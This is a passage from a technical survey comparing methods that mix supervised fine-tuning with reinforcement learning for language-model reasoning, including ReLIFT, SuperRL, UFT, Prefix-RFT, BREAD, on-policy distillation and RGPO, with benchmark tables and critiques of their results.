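| SFT on 8,640 demonstrations, then RL | 8,640 | 508 | 50.8 |
| LUFFY | 46,000 | 584 | 50.9 |
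| ReLIFT | 8,640 | 416 | 52.6 |

The most useful comparison is with the two-stage run on 8,640 demonstrations, which used as many demonstrations as ReLIFT but did not select the hardest problems. ReLIFT scored 1.8 points higher. The replication that reexamined HPT also covers this comparison. The two-stage runs had only 300 steps of RL, while ReLIFT trained for 600 steps.

Another baseline, RL with an added SFT loss, is hard to trust. Its reported average response lengths are identical to those of SFT alone on all six benchmarks, which suggests a copying error.

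ReLIFT also beat both SFT and RL on three other base models, scoring 1.0 to 2.7 points above the better of the two. With Llama-3.1-8B it scored 17.3, below the 20.5 of Meta's instruction-tuned version.

### How often to imitate

Ma and colleagues changed when ReLIFT takes its SFT steps and what it trains on. RL alone scored 46.9 and the untrained model 31.4.

| Version | Average | Tokens per answer |
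|---|---|---|
| ReLIFT | 52.6 | 3,502 |
| SFT step at fixed intervals, every 8 RL steps | 49.1 | 3,716 |
| Demonstrations for problems with at least one success | 45.5 | 5,268 |
| SFT step after every RL step, on the same batch | 23.8 | 6,743 |

Training on demonstrations for problems the model could already solve gave worse results than RL without demonstrations. This supports using success rates to choose which problems to imitate demonstrations for. Imitating after every step was far more harmful and left the model performing worse than when it started.

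A further test varied the buffer size and the highest success rate at which a problem counted as hard. These scores are averages over the five mathematics benchmarks after 400 steps.

| Highest success rate admitted | Buffer of 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41.1 | 49.0 | 47.8 | 45.9 |
| 1/8 | 40.5 | 40.4 | 49.3 | 47.1 |
| 1/4 | 39.2 | 40.3 | 46.7 | 49.1 |

The best score in each row is almost the same, but reaching it requires a larger buffer as the threshold rises. A higher, looser threshold fills the buffer faster, and a larger buffer offsets this by making SFT steps less frequent. Within this range, the frequency of SFT steps seems to matter more than the exact definition of a hard problem. Taking them too often lowers the score by about 9 points between neighbouring settings.

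### SuperRL: any reward at all

*SuperRL* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies RL if any rollout earns a nonzero reward and SFT if none does. With rewards of 0 and 1, this is HPT's rule at $\gamma=0$. The two rules differ when rewards include partial credit. If every rollout earns only 0.1 for correct formatting, SuperRL applies RL even though GRPO's advantages are all zero.

A variant of SuperRL instead requires a positive advantage for the RL update, which would send that prompt to SFT. But if the advantage is measured against the group's mean, as in GRPO, a prompt that every rollout solves has no positive advantage either. It would also go to SFT, although imitation is least useful on prompts the model already solves.

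Liu and colleagues trained models on five mathematics datasets and tested each on seven. SuperRL beat RL in 24 of the 35 combinations, lost in 10 and tied in one. Its largest gain was 29.9 points, from 23.6 to 53.5, for a model trained on the school mathematics dataset GSM8K and tested on LIMO, a set of hard problems. The gate triggered SFT only 19 times in that run. That few supervised updates are unlikely to explain such a large gain, and variation between runs may account for much of it.

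SuperRL did worst on HiTab, a dataset of questions about tables, where it scored 18.5, compared with 30.0 for RL and 38.6 for SFT followed by RL. Liu and colleagues suggest that the gate moved to RL after a single success, before the model had learned a reliable way to read tables. But they also suggest that, on both HiTab and LIMO, frequent SFT held the model too close to the demonstrations. The first explanation implies using more SFT and the second implies using less, and the experiments don't distinguish between them.

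The evidence for the simple gate over the advantage-based one is also weak. Liu and colleagues report that SuperRL did at least as well in 28 of 42 comparisons, but by their printed scores the count is 23. Seven of those 23 come from one training set on which the advantage-based variant collapsed.

### SASR: distance from the demonstrations

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Step-wise Adaptive Integration of Supervised Fine-tuning and Reinforcement Learning for Task-Specific LLMs*, ignore success when choosing an update. Their method, SASR, starts with a period of SFT and records the size of the SFT gradient at the end of it, $G_{\text{warm}}$. Each later step is then SFT with probability

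$$p = \frac{G_{\text{last}}}{G_{\text{last}}+\gamma\,G_{\text{warm}}},$$

and GRPO otherwise. Here $G_{\text{last}}$ is the gradient size at the most recent SFT step, and $\gamma$ is a constant unrelated to HPT's threshold. With $\gamma=1$, the chance of SFT is 1/2 if the gradient is as large as it was after the warm-up, and 2/3 if it has doubled.

Chen and colleagues take a large SFT gradient as a sign that the model has drifted from the demonstrations. This is a rough proxy, because the size of the gradient measures how steeply the KL divergence from the demonstrations changes, not how large the divergence is, and sampling noise can keep the gradient large on a small batch. SASR also updates $G_{\text{last}}$ only at SFT steps, so the estimate goes out of date during a long run of RL.

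A model can solve every problem in its own way and still be far from the demonstrations, so SASR would keep training it to imitate them. CHORD had the same problem when it used a fixed weight. Over many small steps, choosing SFT with probability $p$ moves the model in roughly the same direction as adding the two losses with $\mu=p$, so random switching does not remove a conflict between the losses.

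Chen and colleagues report that SASR improved mathematical reasoning by 12.45 points over SFT and 15.30 over RL. On competition mathematics and logic puzzles, it beat fixed schedules by an average of 8.0 points.

### MIFO: protecting what RL changed

Alternating the two updates gives SFT repeated chances to undo what RL has learned. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners*, propose MIFO to limit this. (They are a different group from the one that measured the conflict ratio.)

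They first compared how much each method depends on its parameter changes. Using the same learning rate, they trained one model by SFT and another by RL, then undid a random half of each model's changes. Average accuracy fell from 35.5 to 29.9 for RL but only from 29.3 to 28.4 for SFT. Undoing a tenth of the SFT changes raised accuracy slightly, to 29.6. In a separate test, they discarded a random half of every gradient during training, which lowered RL's score by 4.23 points and SFT's by 0.7. SFT also changed the parameters much more than RL did in every layer.

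Discarding many of the changes made by SFT therefore does little harm, unlike discarding those made by RL. Yuan and colleagues infer that large SFT updates overwrite small RL ones. This is a hypothesis, because none of these tests measured whether SFT removed a skill learned through RL.

MIFO uses a buffer like ReLIFT's, with two restrictions on the SFT steps. It computes the loss only on the expert tokens where the model's entropy is highest, and it freezes the parts of the network that RL has changed most. To choose those parts, it measures how far each named parameter, typically a whole weight matrix, moved during the RL phase, and keeps a running score:

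$$\tilde{C}_i = \alpha\,C_{i-1} + (1-\alpha)\,\Delta_i.$$

Here $\Delta_i$ contains the distances moved in the current RL phase, $C_{i-1}$ contains the scores kept from earlier phases, and $\alpha$ is the weight on those earlier scores. During SFT, MIFO freezes the $k$ matrices with the highest scores, then unfreezes them for the next RL phase.

The score favours large matrices, because if every entry moves by the same amount, a matrix with four times as many entries scores twice as high. Freezing parameters also does not guarantee that the model's behaviour stays the same, because changes elsewhere in the network can still alter the output. Yuan and colleagues nevertheless report state-of-the-art reasoning results with 1.5% of the SFT data and 20.4% of the RL data that the previous best method used.

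### What eight rollouts can measure

Except for SASR, these gates rely on a success rate estimated from a few rollouts, usually 8. If the attempts are independent, the chance that HPT sends a prompt to SFT depends on the model's true success rate as follows:

| True success rate | Threshold 0 | Threshold 1/8 | Threshold 2/8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 99.7% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 43% | 81% | 96% |
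| 20% | 17% | 50% | 80% |
| 30% | 6% | 26% | 55% |
| 50% | 0.4% | 4% | 14% |

At a threshold of 0, a model that solves a problem one time in five still gets a supervised update on 17% of passes. These updates lose no RL signal, but they push the model towards unfamiliar text on a problem it can solve. ReLIFT's ablation suggests that such updates do harm.

Lucky guesses cause the opposite error. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a model that guesses at random gets at least one of 8 attempts right 90% of the time. A gate that chooses RL after any correct attempt would therefore usually choose RL on such questions, and the model would rarely see the demonstration. Averaging the success rate over several passes would reduce both errors, but HPT, ReLIFT and SuperRL use only the current group of attempts.

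### Abrupt changes of direction

With a hard threshold, a single successful rollout can reverse the direction of training on a prompt. Suppose SFT has been moving the model towards completing the square, and then one rollout solves the problem with the quadratic formula. RL now makes the formula more likely and completing the square correspondingly less likely. If every rollout in the next group fails, SFT moves the model back towards completing the square.

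Ma and colleagues attribute the collapse of their every-step version to conflicting objectives. That version also used about five times as many demonstrations as ReLIFT, so too much imitation alone could have caused the collapse.

If SFT and RL steps share an optimiser, its momentum softens these reversals. With the common momentum setting of 0.9, an SFT gradient retains about half its initial influence seven steps later, so the RL steps that follow still move the model partly towards imitating the demonstrations.

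### Demonstrations for the hardest prompts

Methods that use SFT only when all of the model's attempts at a problem fail apply it to the problems where the expert's reasoning is probably least like the model's own, so SFT may be most disruptive there. None of these papers reports how probable the demonstrations were under the model at each level of difficulty, so the size of this effect is unknown.

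ReLIFT's results suggest that the benefit can outweigh the drawback, since demonstrations for unsolved problems helped and those for easier ones did not. But Ma and colleagues also found the full dataset too hard for Llama-3.1-8B, so they instead trained it on 11,000 problems that DeepSeek-R1 could solve in under 2,048 tokens. A weak model's failure on a problem may not be enough to show that it can learn from a demonstration of the solution.

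MIFO's restriction to high-entropy tokens reduces the disruption, but it leaves out the expert's correction wherever the model is confident in a wrong step.

*MOER* (Zhong, Yang and colleagues, 2026) criticises ReLIFT and similar methods for "static and indiscriminate" expert supervision. "Indiscriminate" is a poor description of ReLIFT, which selects problems the model failed and trains on demonstrations less often as the model improves. However, it trains on each demonstration in full, even if the model needed help with only one step.

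## Expert prefixes, hints and feedback on the model's own text

A full demonstration often gives a model more help than it needs. A model that fails a ten-step problem may be able to finish it from step six. Much of the expert's text then adds no information and only increases the mismatch with what the model would write itself. Some methods therefore give the model only the beginning of an expert solution, or a hint drawn from it, and let the model write the rest. Others let the model write the whole response and use a teacher or a hint to correct it.

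### Starting close to the answer

Suppose a problem takes ten steps, each step offers four choices, and only one path is correct. A model that chooses at random succeeds on average once in $4^{10} = 1{,}048{,}576$ attempts. With 8 rollouts per group, it would need about 131,000 groups to see one success, and the model would learn nothing from GRPO until then. If the model is given the expert's first nine steps, it has one choice left and succeeds once in 4 attempts.

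Once the model has learned the last step, training can start it two steps from the end. It must now make two choices but has already learned the second, so its chance of success is again 1 in 4. Working backwards like this takes about 4 attempts per step, or 40 for the whole problem.

A pretrained model does much better than random choice. If it gets each step right 80% of the time, it solves a ten-step problem in 11% of attempts, and ordinary RL works. At 50% per step, it succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts. Starting from an expert prefix therefore matters most for problems with many steps that the model often gets wrong.

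### UFT's objective and schedule

Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2025), in *UFT*, add a supervised loss on the part of the solution that the model receives. Their method, Unified Fine-Tuning, appends the first $l$ sentences of the solution to the problem as a hint $h_l$ and samples a continuation $y$ from the model. Training maximises

$$\mathcal{J}_{\text{UFT}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{l,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,h_l)}\Big[\mathcal{J}_{\text{value}}(y) - \beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta\log\pi_\theta(h_l\mid x)\Big].$$

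Here $\mathcal{J}_{\text{value}}$ is GRPO's clipped reward term. This term and the KL penalty apply only to the continuation, while the last term raises the probability of the hint. The objective reduces to ordinary RL when there is no hint and to SFT when the hint is the whole solution.

In the experiments $\beta$ is only 0.001, but the hint term as printed is not negligible, because it sums over tokens while the reward term averages over them. In a 500-token continuation, a token with an advantage of 1 has a weight of 0.002 in the reward term, so a hint token counts about half as much.

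The model must eventually work without hints, so UFT shortens them during training. It draws the hint length $l$, in sentences, from a binomial distribution with up to five trials and success probability $p$. Over the first 300 of 500 steps, $p$ falls from 0.95 to 0.05 along a cosine curve, and the last 200 steps use no hints.

| Training step | $p$ | Average hint, in sentences | Chance of no hint |
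|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.95 | 4.75 | Almost 0% |
| 150 | 0.50 | 2.5 | 3% |
| 300 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 77% |

Most prompts already lack a hint by step 300, so removing the remaining hints changes little. An earlier method, R³, draws the hint length uniformly throughout training, so the model still depends on hints at the end. Liu and colleagues found that shortening every hint at fixed intervals made training less stable.

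They trained five models on each of three datasets: the number game Countdown, competition mathematics and logic puzzles. The table gives accuracy averaged over nine tests and the three datasets.

| Training | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6 | 14.3 | 17.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| SFT | 4.5 | 9.4 | 15.3 | 2.5 | 3.9 |
| RL | 3.3 | 16.1 | 32.2 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
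| SFT, then RL | 7.3 | 11.7 | 17.3 | 3.3 | 4.8 |
| R³ | 7.4 | 18.7 | 28.0 | 2.2 | 5.0 |
| UFT | 9.5 | 22.2 | 30.9 | 3.5 | 3.7 |

UFT did best on three of the five models. On the larger Llama model, it did slightly worse than SFT alone. The two-stage baseline was weak on the larger Qwen models, where five epochs of SFT on human-written solutions left accuracy lower than it was before SFT.

The supervised loss on the hints seems useful. With the same hint schedule but without this loss, the model did worse than with SFT followed by RL, and Llama-3.2-1B did worse than with SFT alone. Hints led the model to more correct answers, and the model also learned from their text.

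### What the theorem assumes

UFT's theorem concerns a search tree with $H$ steps and $B$ choices at each. For any RL method without hints, Liu and colleagues prove that some problem requires at least $B^H/4$ complete attempts to reach a 50% success rate. The number of attempts therefore grows exponentially with the length of the solution. With hints, a version of UFT needs a number of order

$$\frac{B\,H^5(\log B)^2}{\Delta^2},$$

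where $\Delta$ is the difference in reward between a correct answer and the next best outcome. This grows only polynomially with length.

The proof makes several assumptions that the trained version doesn't meet:

- The policy has a separate adjustable score for every choice in every state, whereas a language model shares its parameters.
- Hint lengths stay uniformly distributed throughout training instead of shrinking to zero.
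- The algorithm tries every choice at each state along its path, and finally keeps the best policy that it has found.
- The weight $\beta$ is small enough, and the demonstration follows an optimal path.

The constants are large. For ten steps with four choices each, the lower bound without hints is 262,144 attempts. UFT's formal guarantee, starting from random choice and with the experiments' $\Delta$ of 0.9, is an upper bound of about 360 billion attempts, although the tree has only about a million possible answers. The bound with hints is lower than the one without them only at 23 steps or more. The theorem therefore describes how the number of attempts grows with the number of steps, but it can't be used to predict how many attempts hints would save on a particular problem.

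The comparison also favours UFT because its algorithm receives the correct path, while the RL method must find it. If the model has a separate score for every choice, SFT alone could learn that path without exploration. The theorem shows that a demonstration can greatly reduce search, but it doesn't show that UFT uses the demonstration better than SFT followed by RL would.

### Prefix-RFT lets the reward weight the prefix

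UFT's supervised term has the same weight whether or not the hint leads to a correct answer. *Blending Supervised and Reinforcement Fine-Tuning with Prefix Sampling* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) uses the reward to set that weight. Its method, Prefix-RFT, replaces one rollout in each group with a hybrid response, made of the beginning of a demonstration followed by the model's continuation. The hybrid's reward gives a single advantage, which weights the demonstration's tokens as well as the model's.

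If the hybrid is the only correct response among 8, GRPO's usual formula gives its expert prefix an advantage of +2.65. If the hybrid fails and two unaided rollouts succeed, the prefix gets −0.58, so training makes it less likely even if it contains no error. If all 8 responses fail, the prefix contributes nothing.

The importance ratio for an expert token is the model's current probability for that token divided by its probability before the update, so the expert's probability is not needed. The ratio starts at 1, so a token at probability 0.01 gets the full SFT gradient of 0.99 on its logit, multiplied by the advantage. To keep such tokens from dominating, Prefix-RFT trains only on the 20% of prefix tokens where the model's entropy is highest, a restriction MIFO also uses. This skips tokens where the model is confident, even if it disagrees with the expert.

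Early in training, the prefixes cover nearly all of the demonstration. The minimum prefix length then falls along a cosine curve, while the maximum stays fixed. Long early prefixes expose the model to the ends of solutions, which it would rarely see if prefix lengths were chosen uniformly.

Huang and colleagues compared Prefix-RFT with other methods on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The table averages six mathematics benchmarks and three tests in other subjects.

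| Training | Mathematics | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| RL | 45.5 | 57.3 |
| SFT, then RL | 48.2 | 44.8 |
| UFT | 44.2 | 55.8 |
| ReLIFT | 47.8 | 55.5 |
| LUFFY | 50.1 | 57.8 |
| Prefix-RFT | 51.8 | 58.4 |

The averages for RL, SFT followed by RL, and LUFFY exactly match those in the LUFFY paper, so they were probably copied from it. If so, the doubts about that paper's supervised baseline apply here too.

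In ablations, training on the 20% of prefix tokens with the highest entropy beat training on 50% or 80% of them, and the model trained on 80% quickly copied the demonstrations' length. Training on a random 20% only delayed this copying, and training on the lowest-entropy 20% did worse still. Removing the loss on the prefix altogether lowered performance to about the level of RL alone, which agrees with the UFT result.

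Prefix-RFT also needs few demonstrations. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 41.1 with about 45,000 demonstrations, 40.8 with 4,500 and 37.6 with 450, compared with 30.0 for RL. Training on demonstrations from a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model gave 39.8, nearly as good as the 40.6 with demonstrations from a 32-billion-parameter model.

On 256 training problems that RL struggled with, the SFT model solved 85% at least once in 16 attempts and the RL model 14%. Prefix-RFT did better than RL but remained behind SFT, so partial solutions didn't fully replace complete ones on these problems. (Some of SFT's lead may be memorisation, since it had trained on the solutions.)

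### BREAD searches for a starting point

A schedule based on training steps can give a hard problem too little help and an easy one too much. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *BREAD*, instead look for a suitable hint length for each problem. Their group, at the University of Michigan, is separate from those behind CHORD and PEAR. BREAD works as follows:

1. The model writes an ordinary group of rollouts, and GRPO uses them if enough succeed.
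2. Otherwise, BREAD adds the first half of the expert solution to the prompt and samples a new group.
3. If every new rollout fails, it lengthens the hint. If every one succeeds, it shortens the hint.
4. Once a group contains both successes and failures, GRPO trains on it.

With a 16-step expert solution, BREAD might start from the first 8 steps and get only failures, then from the first 12 and get only successes, then from the first 10 and get a mix of both. At 8 rollouts per group, this search takes 24 extra rollouts. BREAD trains only on the continuations, so it has no supervised loss on the expert's text.

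BREAD is for small models that learn poorly from strong experts. In one test, SFT on 1,000 difficult questions with DeepSeek-R1's solutions lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's accuracy on MATH from 49.4% to 40.8%. Under GRPO, nearly half of the 256 prompts in a batch produced no correct rollout. Zhang and colleagues report that BREAD matched or beat SFT followed by GRPO while using about 20% of the tokens in the correct solutions, and that it reduced training compute by about 75% relative to GRPO.

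BREAD's theory uses a simpler setting than UFT's. A student moves one position left or right at random along a line and earns a reward if it reaches position $K$ in time. The expert gets there in $T$ longer jumps. The student can't make those jumps, so it learns nothing from SFT, and a random walk needs on the order of $K^2$ moves. A version of BREAD that starts from the expert's last stop and works backwards needs on the order of $K^2/T$. For $K=100$ and $T=25$, these are 10,000 and 400 moves, ignoring constants. However, SFT fails here because of how the setting is defined. A real language model gives every token some probability, so it can learn something even from a solution that is hard to imitate.

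### MOER's rollback

Prefix-RFT still produces no signal if the model fails even with the prefix. MOER, which Zhong and colleagues introduced in October 2026, replaces a failed hybrid with the full expert solution, which is already in the dataset and so requires no extra generation. Each group therefore contains at least one correct response. When all the model's attempts fail, that response is a whole expert solution, as in LUFFY.

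MOER also treats the model's continuation as off-policy, although the model wrote it. The expert's opening leads the model into contexts that it would rarely reach alone, and the rollback keeps only successful continuations. Zhong and colleagues found that tokens in these continuations were much less probable under the model than those in unaided rollouts. For both the prefix and the continuation, they multiply the SFT gradient by the advantage and by

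$$\frac{p}{\max(p,\,0.1)},$$

where $p$ is the model's probability for the token. Tokens above 0.1 keep their full gradient, while a token at 0.01 keeps a tenth of it.

With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MOER averaged 49.1 on six mathematics benchmarks and 59.0 on three tests of general reasoning, 0.5 and 1.6 points above the strongest baselines in the same paper. But Huang and colleagues report a higher mathematics score, 51.8, for Prefix-RFT with the same base model and training problems. Differences in training or evaluation between research groups are therefore larger than MOER's lead in mathematics.

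### The model has no hints in use

A model trained with prefixes or hints must later solve problems without them. Let $g(x)$ be the problem $x$ with a hint added. Unless a method corrects for the hint, it improves the model's success on $g(x)$, and the improvement may not carry over to $x$. In the worst case, the model learns only to use the hint.

Agrawal, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Context GRPO*, correct for this through the importance ratio. The model generates a response with the hint, but the ratio's numerator uses its probability without the hint:

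$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid g(x),\,y_{<t})}.$$

Both probabilities come from the model itself, so this ratio is always available, unlike the ratio for an expert's text. If the model gives a key token probability 0.8 with the hint and 0.02 without it, the ratio is 0.02/0.8 = 0.025. If the hint barely changes a token's probability, the ratio is about 1.

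Agrawal and colleagues also calculate the average ratio for whole responses. Let $p$ be the success rate without the hint and $q$ the rate with it. Correct guided responses have an average ratio of $p/q$, and incorrect ones have an average of $(1-p)/(1-q)$. If a hint raises success from 1% to 50%, a correct response counts for 0.02 on average and an incorrect one for 1.98. They describe this as giving credit only for successes the model could have reached without the hint.

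This ratio has the same drawback as a correct ratio for demonstrations. It restores the gradient of ordinary RL, which is tiny when the model succeeds 1% of the time. The hint only makes the estimate of that gradient less noisy, and at $p=0$ a guided success has no weight. The actual algorithm is less strict because it applies the ratio token by token, so if a hint affects only a few tokens of a long solution, the rest keep most of their weight.

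To test the method, Agrawal and colleagues selected 595 mathematics problems that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct failed to solve in 64 attempts. For each problem, they added the shortest of five solution prefixes with which the model succeeded at least once in 8 attempts. The baselines include their own versions of BREAD and of POPE, another method that adds solution prefixes without correcting the ratio. The table gives single-attempt accuracy in percent, and the test columns are averages over three benchmarks.

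| Training | 7B, test | 7B, training problems | 3B, test | 3B, training problems | 1.5B, test | 1.5B, training problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8 | 0.7 | 22.0 | 0.3 | 17.2 | 1.2 |
| GRPO | 27.8 | 1.0 | 23.5 | 1.0 | 17.6 | 1.8 |
| BREAD | 29.5 | 5.7 | 22.7 | 4.7 | 17.5 | 2.4 |
| POPE | 30.3 | 6.8 | 24.0 | 6.1 | 17.9 | 2.9 |
| Off-Context GRPO | 31.7 | 6.2 | 25.2 | 1.3 | 19.4 | 2.5 |

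Off-Context GRPO had the best test average at every model size. About two thirds of its 3.9-point gain over GRPO at 7B came from one benchmark, Gaokao2023, where scores varied by 2 to 3 points between runs. The smaller models had only one run each.

At 3B, Off-Context GRPO solved 1.3% of the training problems, barely more than GRPO, while POPE solved 6.1%. This fits the calculation above, because the corrected ratio gives little weight to solutions that depend on the hint, so the model learns fewer of them.

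### Hints only after every attempt fails

*Adaptive Guidance Accelerates Reinforcement Learning of Reasoning Models* (Nath, Lau and colleagues, 2025) had already used the same ratio in its Guide-GRPO method, although Agrawal and colleagues present theirs as the only method to combine guided rollouts with this correction. Guide-GRPO gives a hint only if every unaided rollout fails. GPT-4o wrote the hints from reference solutions, with instructions to suggest a general approach without revealing the solution.

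If 8 unaided rollouts fail, the model writes 8 more with the hint, and all 16 form one group. If 4 of the rollouts with the hint succeed, each success gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. Training therefore also discourages the model's unaided mistakes, which would all have had an advantage of zero in plain GRPO.

Like HPT's gate at a threshold of 0, this rule adds outside help only when GRPO has no signal of its own. Nath and colleagues support their rule with a theorem about one small update. For a problem with success rate $p$ and $k$ unaided rollouts, the expected gain over GRPO is proportional to

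$$p\,(1-p)^k$$

times the average advantage of the guided rollouts, which must be positive. With $k=8$ and that advantage held constant, the gain is largest at a success rate of about 11%. It falls to zero for problems that the model can never solve alone, for the same reason as in Off-Context GRPO. The theorem compares the rule with giving no hints, so it doesn't establish that hinting on every prompt would be worse.

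On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 82.7 with Guide-GRPO and 80.8 with a version of GRPO that discards groups whose rollouts all succeed or all fail. Across mathematics benchmarks, Nath and colleagues report average improvements of up to 4% over plain GRPO for models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters.

### DAgger asks about the learner's own states

Expert prefixes seldom contain the kinds of mistakes that the model makes. RL on the continuations gives some practice in recovering from mistakes, but only through a reward at the end. DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, instead supplies an expert's correction at each state that the learner reaches. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced it in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2011). It repeats four steps:

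1. Train the learner on the demonstrations collected so far.
2. Let the learner act, and record the states that it reaches.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to the dataset and train again.

The expert's answers now cover states that follow the learner's own mistakes. Let $e$ be the rate at which the learner disagrees with the expert in these states, and let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can add to the loss if the expert takes over afterwards. The expected loss over $T$ steps is at most about $uTe$. With $e=0.001$, $T=1{,}000$ and $u=5$, this bound is 5 points, compared with 368 in the worst case for ordinary imitation. If one mistake can ruin every later step, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound grows quadratically with $T$, like the compounding-error bound.

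A human expert teaching a language model would have to supply the next token for thousands of unfinished and often mistaken solutions. A stronger language model can do this automatically.

### On-policy distillation

In on-policy distillation, the student model writes a response, and a teacher model computes its own next-token probabilities at every position. One common loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{OPD}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_T(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\right],$$

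where $\pi_T$ is the teacher. Unlike SFT, it compares the two models in contexts that the student reached itself.

The score of a token that the student wrote is $\log\pi_T - \log\pi_\theta$. Suppose the student multiplies 7 by 8 and writes 54, a token with probability 0.3 under the student and 0.003 under the teacher. Its score is $\log 0.01 \approx -4.6$. If the student then begins a correction with a token that has probability 0.05 under the student and 0.5 under the teacher, that token scores +2.3. These scores penalise the error and encourage the correction, whereas GRPO would give both tokens the same advantage. Distillation also provides a signal when every rollout fails.

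By itself, distillation teaches the student to reproduce the teacher, including the teacher's mistakes. Developers can combine it with RL by maximising

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[r(x,y) - \lambda\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_T(y\mid x)}\right].$$

This is RL with a KL penalty in which the teacher replaces the frozen reference model. The best possible policy weights the teacher's probability for each response by $e^{r/\lambda}$, according to the formula behind CBPO. If the teacher is right half the time and rewards are 0 or 1, this policy is right 73% of the time at $\lambda=1$ and 99% at $\lambda=0.2$. The reward lets the student surpass its teacher, and the teacher's scores guide the student on problems where it has not yet received any reward. The two signals can conflict if the teacher assigns low probability to the wording of a correct answer. CORD's projection experiments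 addressed such conflicts in a version where the model acted as its own teacher when given extra hints.

A teacher can also influence the response while the student is writing it. MENTOR, the method that Jiang, Han and colleagues (2025) propose in *Selective Expert Guidance for Effective and Diverse Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, samples each token from a mixture of the two models:

$$\pi_{\text{mix}} = (1-w_t)\,\pi_\theta + w_t\,\pi_T, \qquad w_t = \min(1,\,H_t/\gamma).$$

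Here $H_t$ is the student's entropy and $\gamma$ is a threshold based on the entropies in the batch. The teacher chooses the token when the student is very uncertain and has little influence when the student is confident. GRPO then trains on these mixed responses alongside ordinary rollouts. Mixed responses contribute nothing unless they earn more than the average ordinary rollout, so the student isn't penalised for failures the teacher may have caused. The weight on the mixed responses also falls during training.

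### RGPO trains on the model's own guided corrections

Phan, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization*, use reference solutions to help a model correct itself, without a live teacher. Their method, RGPO, first runs ordinary RL on unaided rollouts. It then shows the model part of the reference solution, along with feedback on its attempts, and asks for a new answer that stands on its own. RGPO keeps the new answer only if it earns a higher reward than every unaided attempt. The supervised loss trains the model to produce that answer from the original prompt, without the hint:

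$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RGPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}} - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\tilde y}\big[\log\pi_\theta(\tilde y\mid x)\big],$$

where $\tilde y$ is an answer that passed this test.

RGPO divides each reference solution into equal parts and starts by showing the model none of them. After each pass over the data, it reveals one more part of a solution if every attempt at the problem failed and hides one if any succeeded. With 8 attempts, hints tend to shrink once the model's success rate per attempt exceeds 8.3%, the rate at which all 8 fail half the time.

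At a 1% success rate, 8 unaided attempts have a 7.7% chance of producing at least one correct answer. If a hint raises the rate to 30%, using it on 4 of the 8 attempts increases that chance to 77%. Phan and colleagues prove that replacing unaided attempts with guided ones improves the odds, for the same total number of attempts, whenever the hint raises the success rate. They report that RGPO outperformed RL baselines on both text and image tasks.

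When a hint leads the model to a correct answer, RGPO reinforces the tokens that depended on the hint much more strongly than Off-Context GRPO does. If a key token has probability 0.8 with the hint and 0.02 without it, RGPO's supervised loss pushes the token's score up by 0.98 before weighting. Off-Context GRPO multiplies the same push by a ratio of 0.025, which leaves about 0.02 before the advantage is applied. RGPO can therefore teach a step that the model would almost never find alone, but it may also teach reasoning that makes sense only with the hint. A reward based only on the final answer can't rule this out.

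### The costs of a teacher

A developer can collect demonstrations once and reuse them, but on-policy distillation needs the teacher throughout training. With 128 prompts, 8 rollouts per prompt and 1,000 tokens per rollout, the teacher must score about a million new tokens at every step. Scoring is faster than generating because the teacher can process all the tokens of a finished response in parallel. MENTOR needs the teacher during generation, so the student drafts several tokens at a time and the teacher checks them together. RGPO uses no teacher but needs reference solutions and a second round of rollouts.

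The teacher must also provide probabilities, not just text, which rules out many models available only through a company's interface. Differences in tokenisation are as much an obstacle here as for importance ratios, so Jiang and colleagues require a teacher with the same vocabulary as the student, such as a larger model or one adapted to the subject. SFT has neither restriction because it needs only written solutions, which the student can retokenise.

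The quality of the feedback depends on how well the teacher predicts what should follow text that it would rarely write. After the student writes that 7 times 8 is 54, a good teacher gives a correction high probability, but a weaker one may give more to a fluent continuation that accepts 54, because language models learn to continue the text they are given. Adding a verifiable reward helps, but the teacher's feedback can still outweigh it. At $\lambda=1$, a correct answer adds 1 point, while a single token with a hundredth of the probability under the teacher that it has under the student subtracts 4.6.

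## Joining supervised losses to preference optimisation

Most of the methods described so far rely on an automatic check of the model's answer. No such check exists for requests like advice on handwriting, so developers collect pairs of responses and record which one a person or a judge model prefers. DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the model directly on these pairs. Developers usually run SFT first and DPO afterwards, which raises the same question of whether to merge the stages. Another reason to add a supervised loss is that DPO alone can make the preferred response less likely.

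### DPO's loss

DPO starts from the formula behind CBPO, in which the best policy $\pi^*$ under a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ is the reference model's distribution reweighted by $e^{r/\beta}$. Rearranging the formula expresses the reward $r$ through the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x),$$

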